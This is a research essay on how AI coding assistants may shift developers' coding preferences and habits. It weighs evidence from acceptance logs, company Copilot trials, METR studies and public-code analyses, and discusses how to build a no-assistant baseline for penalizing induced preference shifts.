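*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own developers, found that the factors predicting who tries such a tool differ from those predicting who keeps using it. A researcher who corrects for differences between adopters and non-adopters therefore also has to correct for differences between adopters who keep using the tool and those who stop.

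Comparing each developer's earlier and later use doesn't rule out a better model as a cause of the rise, because GitHub could have improved Copilot over the same period. Separating the effect of experience from that of product changes would require comparing people who started at different times but received suggestions from the same version, and even then, early adopters may differ from late ones. Dohmke and colleagues cite both learning and "product improvements" to explain the rise. GitHub's *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle* (2023), which announced the research, mentions only that developers became more familiar with the tool.

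Another comparison points to the model as the reason acceptance rose. ITPro gives an acceptance rate of 26% at launch, after a year-long preview. Over the next year, newcomers accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months. If the 26% includes people who had used the preview, then people with less practice accepted more, so practice can't explain the increase.

New models don't always raise acceptance. In the log that Jiang and colleagues studied, accepted suggestions came from older editor versions, a proxy for older models. The editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate were the two most important inputs when they predicted acceptance. An analysis that leaves out the model version could therefore overestimate or underestimate habituation.

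No newer series of comparable size seems to track acceptance by how long developers have used the assistant. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports a much steeper rise during one company's rollout of the assistant DeputyDev, from 4.7% to 38% in six months. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, about 17 times the rise for Copilot. But the amount of code the assistant generated grew about a thousandfold, so the early rate is based on very little use, and the users and their tasks had probably changed by the end. The series is poor evidence of habituation because it tracks the whole rollout, not individual developers.

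### When people work, and on what

The data from Ziegler and colleagues cover four weeks in early 2022, during which the model didn't change and users had little time to habituate. Acceptance among users in the United States still followed a weekly pattern, averaging 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. The gap between working hours and weekends is 0.13 in log-odds, nearly as large as the rise in acceptance over Copilot users' first six months.

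Developers might accept more suggestions at weekends because they are more relaxed, or because different people are working on different things. To separate these explanations, Ziegler and colleagues predicted acceptance from both the time and each developer's usual schedule. The time itself had very little effect, but it mattered whether the developer normally worked then. Someone who worked mainly on weekdays accepted a smaller share of suggestions on the rare weekends when she wrote code. People who worked mainly on weekdays also had lower acceptance rates in general. So a developer who takes up or drops a weekend project could change her acceptance rate without changing how she judges code.

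Developers also accepted more suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, so a move from TypeScript to Python would look like habituation in a log that doesn't record the language.

Length may have a similar effect. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025) reports that more than 400 developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, which implies that accepted suggestions were about half as long as rejected ones. If a developer's work starts to need shorter completions, her acceptance rate may rise for that reason alone.

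### After the developer presses Tab

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long accepted code lasted. The table gives averages across 2,019 developers, as shares of the completions they accepted.

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Less than a third altered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Within ten minutes, developers had deleted or heavily changed 24% of what they accepted, more than half of it within 30 seconds. This fits the habit of accepting first and checking afterwards. *Evolving with AI* cites a similar result for the Ansible tool, whose users later deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

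Developers who kept more of the code they accepted didn't feel noticeably more productive. Perceived productivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the acceptance rate, but only 0.06 with the share of accepted completions still unchanged after 30 seconds and zero with the share unchanged after ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a completion can be valuable as a template even if the developer rewrites it. For a designer worried about habituation, the weak correlations also mean that asking developers how much the assistant helps them would reveal little about whether they still revise its code.

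Persistence would be better evidence of how carefully developers check suggestions if researchers tracked it over months of use. Suppose a developer accepts more suggestions each month and revises fewer of them, while the model stays the same. That pattern could come from better prompting, less care or a change in taste, but not from a shift toward accepting rough drafts and fixing them later. Ziegler's data cover only four weeks, which is too short for this test, and Dohmke and colleagues report only acceptance.

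### Two years of editor logs

*Evolving with AI* follows the same people for much longer. Its researchers, at JetBrains and the University of California, Irvine, took logs from 800 devices that were active in both October 2022 and October 2024. Half belonged to "AI users", who had used JetBrains AI Assistant at least once a month from April to October 2024, and half to people who had never used it. The assistant offers chat, code generation and completion, and the study doesn't separate the three. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools.

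| Logged action | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | Survey answers on a related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edit their code more, 50% no change |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% reuse more outside code, 44% no change |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% better code |
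| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switch context more, 53% no change |

For every 100-character increase in monthly typing, AI users' monthly deletions rose by 17, compared with 10 for non-users. AI users don't seem to have stopped correcting code, but the logs don't link deletions to accepted suggestions. They may have been deleting their own typing, or suggestions they had accepted too readily.

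The contrast between the groups is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers acknowledge that people who adopt AI may already differ in motivation, experience and type of work, and that "non-users" may use other companies' tools. The way they chose the groups could also have produced part of the difference. Every AI user had to be active in each of the last months of the study, while a non-user had to be active only in October 2022 and October 2024. Months without activity counted as zero, so this rule alone would tilt the AI users' trend upward.

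The statistical model also fits one straight line per group from October 2022 without using each person's adoption date, so it can't show whether the change began with adoption. A sharp break in each developer's log soon after first use would be better evidence that the assistant was responsible, and a gradual change over the following months would be better evidence of habituation.

The researchers emphasize the gap between what developers do and what they notice. Half of the survey respondents reported no change in how often they edited their code, while in the logs AI users' deletions grew 13 times as fast as non-users'. The researchers attribute this to the limits of people's memory and self-assessment. That may be right, but JetBrains recruited the respondents separately and the logs are anonymous, so nobody could compare a developer's answers with her log. The questions and the logs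 also measure different things, since a developer asked about "editing or modifying" her code may not count every backspace.

Still, the result is a reason not to rely on surveys to detect induced preference shifts. If developers overlook a large change in how much they delete, they could easily overlook a shift of 0.15 log-odds in their preferences.

### Whether developers check less

Most of the newer evidence on checking concerns agents, which write larger pieces of code and run commands, and much of it is self-reported. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. 82% reported spending less time writing code, and the engineers' answers showed a modest shift toward verification between the surveys. That is some evidence against a general decline in care, but the engineers may have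 had more code to check, so they could have spent more time checking overall while checking each line less. Both surveys also excluded anyone who wasn't currently using an assistant, so the results leave out people who had given up on AI.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer to measuring habituation directly. It compares the early and late decisions of people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that someone must approve before it is added to the main code. Over time, the approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%.

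Reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents may have written better code. To tell these apart, the study examines 108 reviewers who had dealt with at least two agents, looking at each agent's pull requests separately. If one agent had improved, approval should have risen mainly for that agent. The test is sensible, but it can't rule out that all the agents improved, and competing companies were releasing better models over the same period.

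The median time to complete a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but this includes time a pull request spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show whether reviewers had become hasty. The study suggests that reviewers may have built up a backlog or put routine requests from agents at the bottom of it. To measure care, a researcher would need to know at least how long the reviewer had the code open.

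Logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show why developers who approve fewer actions aren't necessarily paying less attention. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without asking permission throughout about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users did so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. A developer who presses Tab quickly and reads the code afterwards has made a similar change, but she would look careless in a log that records only acceptances.

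In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of survey respondents felt that their attention to what agents did was limited or had declined, but one interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. A developer interviewed for *Evolving with AI* reported triple-checking AI-written code and still feeling uneasy. Averages across such developers could stay level while some stopped checking and others started checking more. A designer would therefore need to estimate care separately for each developer, or at least for each group.

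### The missing record of taste

A change in developers' taste has the least evidence of the six explanations. No published study appears to have followed the same developers over time and measured which idioms they use with the assistant off. JetBrains' logs can't show this because they record how many characters a developer types, not the characters themselves. Jiang and colleagues had the code that developers wrote between suggestions, but measured only its length. A researcher could use the same data to count loops and compact forms in each developer's own code from month to month.

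JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), a summary of the two-year study, says that logs can show that workflows are changing, "but not why". Likewise, an acceptance log can show that a developer now responds differently to similar suggestions, provided that it records the model version, programming language and project. It can't show how much of the change comes from skill, care or taste without other measurements.

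Under the method of Carroll and colleagues, an estimator trained only on acceptances would treat Copilot's rise of 0.15 as a change in preferences, and the method would penalize the policy for any part of the rise above the baseline. If the rise actually came from a better model, this would penalize the company for improving its product.

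## Experiments with developers and the search for a no-assistant baseline

Usage logs record what developers do with an assistant, but a shift penalty also requires an estimate of what they would have come to prefer without it. Researchers can estimate this by randomly assigning developers to groups that use different tools. They first have to decide what the comparison group should get.

### Random code and five substitutes for it

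Carroll and colleagues approximated natural preference change with users who were shown slates from a random recommender. That makes sense for videos, because a random slate still contains something to watch, and the viewer's choice is some evidence of her taste. But a developer would reject nearly all random code and soon switch the assistant off, and her rejections wouldn't show whether she was coming to prefer loops or compact code.

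Five substitutes are more promising. The table shows them applied to the developer from the opening section. She would have chosen the compact form 10% of the time in January and 60% in July, but 30% in July if she had never had the assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Substitute | Whose preferences serve as the baseline | Baseline | Apparent shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from before adoption | Her own in January | 10% | 50 points | Includes changes that would have happened anyway |
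| Randomized group without the assistant | Similar developers in July | 30% | 30 points | The group gets access, or picks up the idiom from colleagues |
| Period with the assistant off | Her own in July | 60% | 0 points | She keeps the taste she has acquired |
| Earlier model not trained on acceptance | Similar developers who use that model | 45% | 15 points | The earlier model has habits of its own and may be worse |
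| Random choice among correct idioms | Similar developers who see a random mix | 40% | 20 points | A random mix also influences people |

Code a developer wrote before adopting the assistant is the only one of these that shows her own starting point. It suits the part of the 2022 penalty that uses initial preferences, but she may have written it for a different project or an older version of the language. Someone who learned to program with an assistant has no such code.

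Comparing developers who have the assistant with a group without it measures the whole effect of having one, including effects that no change in training could remove, such as seeing a lot of common idioms. Switching the assistant off shows what a developer now writes by herself, which estimates her current preferences. It would estimate the no-assistant baseline only if her taste drifted back, which might take months or never happen.

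The comparison with an earlier model is closest to the vendor's decision, which is how to train the assistant, not whether developers should have one. But the earlier model may be slower or make more mistakes, and both affect how people respond. A fairer test would compare two models built from the same base and released on the same day, with only one trained on suggestion acceptance.

One proposal is to choose among idioms at random, though nobody appears to have tried this on a coding assistant. The system would generate several completions, run the project's tests, discard those that fail, sort the rest by idiom and show one idiom at random. Developers would still get useful code, but the policy could no longer favour the idioms that earn the most reward. Two versions that pass the same tests may still differ in speed or in cases the tests don't cover. Running tests also takes longer than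 a developer will wait for a completion, so the company would probably have to limit the experiment to patterns it can rewrite automatically, such as simple loops. It would also have to choose how often to show each idiom, since showing them all equally often could expose a developer to rare forms far more than her colleagues' code would.

### Three company trials of Copilot

One of the largest attempts to withhold an assistant from some developers began at Microsoft in September 2022. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses it together with trials at the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, which then mainly offered completions.

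| Company | Developers | Design | When the rest got access | Had used Copilot by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | About half got access, chosen individually or by team | Spring 2023, after about eight months | 75.6% of the treated group, 64.0% of the control group |
| Accenture | 320 | 61% got access, along with training | December 2023, after about four months | 69.4% of the treated group, 24.4% of the control group |
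| Manufacturer | 3,054 | Everyone got access, in random order | Within six weeks | No lasting control group |

Some developers in the control group of Microsoft's trial started asking for Copilot, in some cases because they were working on AI products, so Microsoft ended the trial early. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants.

For a clean comparison, Cui and colleagues cut the data just before the control groups began using Copilot in large numbers, which left 29 weeks at Microsoft and 21 at Accenture. Only 44% of Microsoft's treated group had tried Copilot by then. Many of those had signed up after reminder emails in the second half of February 2023, so they had used it for about six weeks at most when the clean period ended in late March. In GitHub's logs, the acceptance rate was only 3.2 percentage points higher in users' second three months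 than in their first three. Microsoft's control group therefore began using Copilot in large numbers before most of the treated developers had had much time to habituate to it.

Low uptake also shrinks the measured difference. If Copilot moved each user's taste by 20 points and 44% of the group used it, the two groups would differ by less than 9 points on average. Researchers can correct for this by scaling the difference up, as Cui and colleagues do, but that also magnifies the noise.

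The estimates over time from Cui's team are noisy. The team measured output, mainly in pull requests, and separated each developer's first three months with Copilot from later months.

| Effect of Copilot on pull requests | First three months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Observational estimate | +2.16% | +10.55% |
| Experimental estimate | +32.39% | +31.51% |

The observational estimate compares developers before and after they chose to start using Copilot. The rise it shows could come from practice, from improvements to Copilot, or from keen adopters taking on more work. The experimental estimate relies only on who was randomly offered access, which rules out the last explanation, but its standard errors of 18 and 22 percentage points are so large that it is consistent with a steep rise, a steep fall or no change. Even a trial with thousands of developers may be unable to trace a gradual change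 once the control group has the tool. A measure of idiom might do somewhat better, because pull request counts are unusually noisy. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks recorded.

Cui and colleagues also compared acceptance rates by tenure and by prior productivity. Developers who had been at Microsoft for less than the median time accepted 25.4% of suggestions and the others 24.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. Because tenure measures time at the company and not time using Copilot, this comparison is of little use for studying habituation. Developers who had been less productive before the trial accepted 25.9%, compared with 24.2% for the more productive half. That difference is statistically significant and equals 0.09 in log-odds, more than half of the rise in acceptance over Copilot users' first six months. If people could volunteer for the comparison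 group, a gap of this size could arise just from who signed up.

None of the outcomes measures what the code looked like. But the companies may still have the code from those months, and the control group's code would show how idioms changed at Microsoft over 29 weeks with hardly any Copilot use. The treated group's code would be harder to interpret because it mixes what developers wrote themselves with completions they accepted.

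### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced software engineers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without, according to Fortune. The engineers expected to work faster with the tools, but their tasks took 19% longer with them.

The trial randomized tasks rather than developers, so a developer might use AI on one task and work without it on the next, carrying over any habits she had formed from using it. Her code from the tasks without AI therefore can't serve as a no-assistant baseline, but it is good evidence of what she prefers now because it comes from real work on projects she knows.

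METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimates had moved toward a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem.

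In a preference baseline, this selection would hide the shifts that matter most, because the missing developers would be those who depend on the assistant most. Suppose half of a company's developers have shifted by 30 points and the other half haven't shifted at all, so the true average is 15. If half of those who shifted refuse to work without the assistant, the average among the remaining developers is 10. A designer who relied on that figure would underestimate the average shift by a third.

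METR is considering several remedies for different parts of the problem. Shorter, better-paid experiments could persuade more developers to work without AI for a few days, which is long enough to sample their current preferences but too short to observe months of natural change. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding tasks they dislike, and would let researchers compare how different people solve the same problem. A no-assistant baseline requires randomizing by developer, so that some never use AI during the study, but METR expects this to increase refusals.

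In other settings, companies can keep comparison groups for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes how researchers used Facebook's holdout group, a set of users whom the company leaves out of its experiments, to study the effects of advertising over nine years. They wanted a long period because users can take a while to adjust. But few people will complain about missing ads, whereas developers without an assistant lose a tool they want. A vendor could more easily keep a holdout group on an older model, as long as that model was good enough that people didn't leave.

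### Influence through other people's code

Even a developer who never uses an assistant reads and extends code from colleagues who do. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a relevant two-phase experiment. In the first phase, developers added a search filter to a deliberately messy Java application for finding recipes. They produced 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution without AI.

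The second group worked about equally fast on both kinds of code, and the quality of the results didn't differ significantly overall. But the code they inherited seemed to affect what they wrote. Of the 40 who extended AI-assisted solutions, seven introduced long conditions that combined several checks, compared with one of the 35 in the control group. This typically happened when the existing code checked two things in one line and the new developer added a third. Nine developers in the control group introduced methods that pass around many bare numbers and strings, compared with three in the other group. The researchers compared many such features, so some of these differences may be chance, but they illustrate how an assistant could influence people who don't use it.

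Such spillover makes a control group look more like the treated group, so the measured shift is too small. Assigning whole teams to the same tool reduces the problem. Microsoft did this for 1,130 of its developers but assigned another 616 individually, some of whom may have shared code with colleagues who had Copilot.

The first phase also shows why a designer needs a comparison group. Borg and colleagues searched the solutions for functional constructs, which can replace loops much as the compact form does. They found new ones in 87% of the AI-assisted solutions and 76% of those written without AI. Without the second group, someone comparing the AI-assisted solutions with the original application might have concluded that AI had pushed developers toward that style. The 11-point difference could easily be chance in groups this small. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because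 the researchers assigned people to AI partly by their stated preference, to make them less likely to break the rules.

When a habitual AI user had written the first solution with AI, the second developer's result scored an estimated 0.10 points higher on a ten-point scale of code quality. Having an advanced Java programmer in the first phase, rather than a beginner, raised the score by 0.17 points. Participants were not assigned to become habitual users, so the gain may reflect the kind of person who becomes one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every effect of long use as harmful.

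Recruiting developers who have never used an AI assistant will only get harder. Borg's team began signing up volunteers in late 2024, and 74% of the 449 had already programmed with one. A company that sets up a no-assistant group today would mostly get former users, so it would measure what happens when people stop using an assistant.

### When the baseline moves and the developer doesn't

The 2022 penalty treats an induced shift as a difference between two courses a developer's preferences could take, so an assistant can induce a shift by keeping her from changing as she otherwise would have. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment, carried out through Anthropic's fellowship programme, that suggests how this could happen with skill.

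Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The largest gap was in questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin attribute that gap to the errors that the other group ran into and had to fix by themselves.

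In the acceptance model described earlier, skill affects how much effort checking takes. The unaided programmers learned to spot errors in Trio code, so their baseline effort fell over the session. For those who let the assistant do the work, it stayed closer to its starting level. A designer who compared this second group only with their earlier selves would see little change and no reason for a penalty, because the loss appears only in comparison with the group that learned.

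Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, while those who delegated the writing or debugging averaged less than 40%. These subgroups had between two and seven members, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect completions to harm learning more than chat does, because the developer doesn't have to think of a question, but they didn't test this. They also gave the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

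Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies show that it can be hard to keep a no-assistant group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to verify that people followed the rules. An employer can more easily block its own assistant, but it can't block a chatbot on a developer's phone.

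### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

The designs so far compare developers while they are using different tools. If one group accepts more suggestions, its suggestions may be better. Google's search advertising team had the same problem with "ads blindness", in which people gradually learn to ignore ads. People who see worse ads click less because those ads are worse and because they may have stopped looking.

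In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated the two effects by showing both groups the same ads for a period after the experiment. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what users had learned. In a summary of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they say that much of the method isn't specific to advertising and could apply to questions such as how people use a feature.

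The follow-up check suggested earlier for A/B tests is a simple version of this design. A fuller version for completions could work like this:

1. The company assigns teams at random to two groups and gives both the same model for two weeks, to confirm that they respond alike.
2. For three months, one group uses the model trained on acceptance. The other uses a comparison model, such as one from the same base without that training.
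3. Both groups then switch to the same model with the same display threshold. The company stops updating it, so that it can't adapt to either group.
4. In places where a loop and the compact form would both be correct, the system picks one of them at random to show, and the company compares how often each group accepts it.
5. A sample of developers from each group chooses between finished versions side by side. The company also compares reading times, later edits and the code people write while the assistant is off.
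6. The company repeats the comparison two months later to find out how much of the difference has faded.

During the three months, again with invented figures, the group with the acceptance-trained model might accept the compact form 60% of the time and the comparison group 40%. Once both use the same model, the rates are 50% and 42%. So 12 points of the original 20-point gap came from the suggestions themselves or faded quickly, and the other 8 reflect a more lasting change in the developers. In the side-by-side test, the groups choose the compact form 45% and 43% of the time.

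In log-odds, the gap in acceptance is 0.32 and the gap in side-by-side choices is 0.08. Under the simple acceptance model, taste therefore accounts for about a quarter of the lasting change, and the rest comes from developers spending less effort on checking. Bug counts could help show whether they spend less effort because they have become more skilled or less careful.

A large vendor could run such a test. If acceptance rates vary between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the company would need about 100 developers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8 points. It would need about 600 per group to detect a gap of 3.2 points, the size of the early rise among Copilot users. Both numbers would be higher if the company assigned whole teams instead of individual developers, but JetBrains has already run a test with about 3,500 users.

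The timing is harder to get right. People sometimes respond to a new tool with curiosity or reluctance that wears off. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which proposes a way to estimate such changes in online experiments, warns that early curiosity makes a company overestimate a lasting effect and early reluctance makes it underestimate one. A company could wait a few weeks after the switch for these reactions to settle, but some of the habits it wants to measure may fade in the meantime. The problem is worse if the comparison group had no assistant, since its members would be new to the assistant when the final comparison started.

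The design also measures only the difference between the two models. If both make developers careless to the same degree, the groups will respond alike afterwards and the company will find no effect. To detect that carelessness, the company would need a group without an assistant, and it would face the same difficulties that Microsoft and METR encountered.

The result is an average for a group, whereas the 2022 method needs a forecast for each developer under policies that nobody has used yet. An experiment therefore can't replace the learned user model, but it can test it. Before the trial, the company could simulate both models on the same developers, then compare the predicted gap with the observed one. If the user model predicts a shift in taste of 20 points and the side-by-side test finds 2, a penalty based on that model would mostly correct for a shift that didn't happen.

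## Public code, retraining and the drifting reference point

A designer who can't run an experiment might use public code to estimate what developers would do without an assistant. If Python programmers use the compact form in 40% of the places where it would fit, the designer might set the baseline at 40%. But assistants now write some of that code, and companies train new assistants on it.

### Two routes back into the model

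On the slow route, a developer accepts a compact line and commits it to the project's history. If the project is public, a company may copy it into the training corpus for its next model. That model then learns the compact form as something programmers ordinarily write. Nothing in the line shows that an assistant proposed it, or whether the developer read it before pressing Tab. The process takes months or longer, because the company has to collect the code, train a model and release it.

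Interaction logs are the fast route into training. Cursor, for example, retrains Tab on acceptances every two hours. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company may train on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans from 24 April unless the user opts out. This data may include accepted or modified suggestions, the code around the cursor, and how the user moves between files. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are enterprise-owned repositories and, according to Heise's *Only with opt-out*, students and teachers who get the Pro plan free. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it may use snippets that Copilot processes while someone works in one.

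GitHub had already trained on interaction data from Microsoft's employees, and it reports that acceptance rates rose in several languages as a result.

The fast route's advantage for a designer is that a log can keep the assistant's suggestions separate from what the developer typed, while a public repository mixes the two. But GitHub's new data come only from individual subscribers who haven't opted out, so a baseline built on them would leave out most code written under a company's style guide. And a developer who opts out can still contribute accepted suggestions through the slow route by publishing a project full of them.

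### How the assistant's share biases the baseline

Suppose people use idiom B in 40% of cases, the model uses it in 70%, and the model writes 30% of new code. The share of B in new code is then

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49%,

although no person has changed. If h is the rate at which people use the idiom, m the rate at which the model uses it, and a the share of code that the model writes, new code shows

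(1 − a)h + am = h + a(m − h)

The bias is a(m − h), the AI share of new code times the difference between the model's rate of using the idiom and people's. Here it is 0.3 × 30, or 9 percentage points. If the model used the idiom as often as people do, there would be no bias however much code it wrote. The bias is negative for idioms the model uses less often than people do. Older code dilutes the bias, so if new code makes up a quarter of the corpus and people wrote the rest, the idiom's rate in the whole corpus is about 42%.

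Now suppose the designer takes a developer's initial preferences to be 49% for B and 51% for the alternative, A. Suppose also, for simplicity, that developers accept an idiom as often as they would use it. The table applies the penalty described earlier for Cursor's simple reward, w(p − b). Here p is the developer's chance of accepting the suggestion, b is her chance of accepting it under the baseline, and the weight w is one-half.

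| Developer and suggestion | Penalty if b comes from human code | Penalty if b comes from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Has moved from 40% to 60% on B, sees B | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| Hasn't changed, sees B | 0 | −0.045 |
| Hasn't changed, sees A | 0 | 0.045 |

The first developer's shift looks like 11 points instead of 20, so the penalty is just over half what it should be. With a developer who hasn't changed, the policy gains reward for showing B and loses reward for showing A, the form she prefers. All three errors favour B, the idiom the model already overuses.

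The bias matters most for people who learned to program with an assistant. They have no code from before they used one, so a designer has to guess their initial preferences from the code other people write.

### How much public code AI writes

The most careful estimate, from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), is that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions from developers in the United States at the end of 2024. The estimates were 23% to 24% for Germany and France, 20% for India, and lower for Russia and China.

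To get these figures, they trained a classifier to distinguish human functions from AI ones. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description, so the pairs did the same job in different styles. Given a random AI function and a random human one, the classifier scores the AI function higher 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots.

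Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and when most code is human, false alarms can inflate the total. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Daniotti and colleagues correct for this with the formula

AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

As a hypothetical example, if the classifier flags 80% of AI-written functions, 5% of human-written ones and 30% of all functions, the estimated AI share is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or one-third.

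The correction assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same. But if developers pick up an assistant's habits, their own code starts to look like AI code. Suppose AI writes 25% of functions, and the classifier now flags 15% of human functions instead of 5%. It then flags 31% of all functions, and the formula, which still uses the old false-alarm rate, overestimates the AI share at 35%. Daniotti and colleagues included some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024 because styles evolve, which should reduce this error but can't rule it out.

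Detectors also do worse on some languages than others. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate for the worst language was ten times the overall rate. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found that the share of code flagged as AI-generated was falling in active repositories. This may be because newer models write code that older detectors don't recognize.

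Researchers can measure AI-written code without a detector by counting the marks that AI agents leave, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a commit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that traceable AI pull requests supplied 20.6% of the lines merged into 1,152 repositories in the second quarter of 2026 (95% interval 17.9% to 23.2%). The previous quarter's figure, from slightly fewer repositories, was 11.1%. But agents leave clearer marks than completion tools do, as Robbes and Matricon (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?*, so a count of marks misses most of the code that developers accept with Tab.

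Even for agents, the count depends on where researchers look. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found that searching only for known bot accounts undercounts Claude Code by a factor of 30. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found signs of agents in 72% of new projects and 26% of older ones, but these figures include projects where the agent wrote only a few lines.

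The 30% in the example is therefore close to the best estimate for American Python code at the end of 2024. The share is probably higher now that agents are common, though none of these counts covers both agents and completions in 2026. Daniotti and colleagues put the share at 37% for developers who had just joined GitHub and 27% for the most experienced. With the same 30-point gap between model and human, the bias would be 11 points for the newcomers and 8 for the veterans.

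### What has changed in public code

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *code-transformed*, looked for the influence of language models in 22,074 repositories linked to research papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and the third quarter of 2025. They sorted the names in each file into types, such as single letters, camelCase (maxLength) and snake_case (max_length). They averaged the results by file and then by repository so that a few large projects wouldn't dominate. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Names also grew longer. The models they tested tended to write names that were longer and in snake_case.

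That rise of 9.1 points doesn't show that any programmer changed her habits. If AI wrote 29% of the code in the later repositories, and models used snake_case for 72% of function names, pasted code alone would account for all of it:

0.71 × 40.7% + 0.29 × 72% ≈ 49.8%

The 72% is invented, and the 29% comes from a different set of developers, but neither is implausible for these repositories. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much of the code AI had written. The 2025 repositories also accompany different papers from the 2023 ones, so some of their programmers will be students who learned to code later. The trend could rise because assistants write more code, existing programmers change, or new programmers replace old ones.

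Some of the trends began before language models became common, though Xu and colleagues think the models probably sped them up. In C and C++, variable names became shorter, even though the models tend to generate longer ones.

Xu and colleagues also measured complexity, partly by counting the decision points in a program. The models' Python solutions to programming problems were more complex than human ones by this measure, but the repositories showed no clear trend. Other measures of the repositories, including the estimated number of bugs, did move toward the models' values after early 2023.

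Their similarity test suggests why a model's influence might depend on how people use it. They compared human and AI solutions to contest problems, using a score that is 1 when two programs contain the same words in the same proportions. When GPT-4.1 wrote Python from the problem description alone, its code scored 0.25 against the human solution. When it had the human solution to revise, it scored 0.50. For Llama 4 Maverick, the scores were 0.23 and 0.85. So m in the bias formula isn't a fixed property of a model. An assistant that can see a developer's loops may write more loops itself, which would narrow the gap between its code and the developer's and reduce the bias.

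Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied a broader range of public projects, in six languages. They took 27 measurements of the names in each repository and used them to calculate the average distance between repositories. This distance was 19.7% smaller among Python repositories created in the third quarter of 2025 than among those created in early 2023. Naming in the other five languages also became more uniform recently, but at different times and in different ways.

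Projects that mentioned AI tools in their commits used more snake_case in Python and more camelCase in JavaScript and Java, in each case the style that was already common. This suggests that assistants strengthen each language's existing convention rather than spreading one style everywhere. If so, a designer would see the largest bias in idioms that were already popular. Tamura and Tsugawa do not claim that AI caused the convergence, because a commit can mention an AI tool even if AI wrote none of the code, and many people use assistants without mentioning it.

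In the study by Daniotti and colleagues, developers who used AI more also tried more new combinations of libraries, though the effect came almost entirely from experienced developers. A developer could therefore converge on the same variable names as everyone else while using a wider range of libraries.

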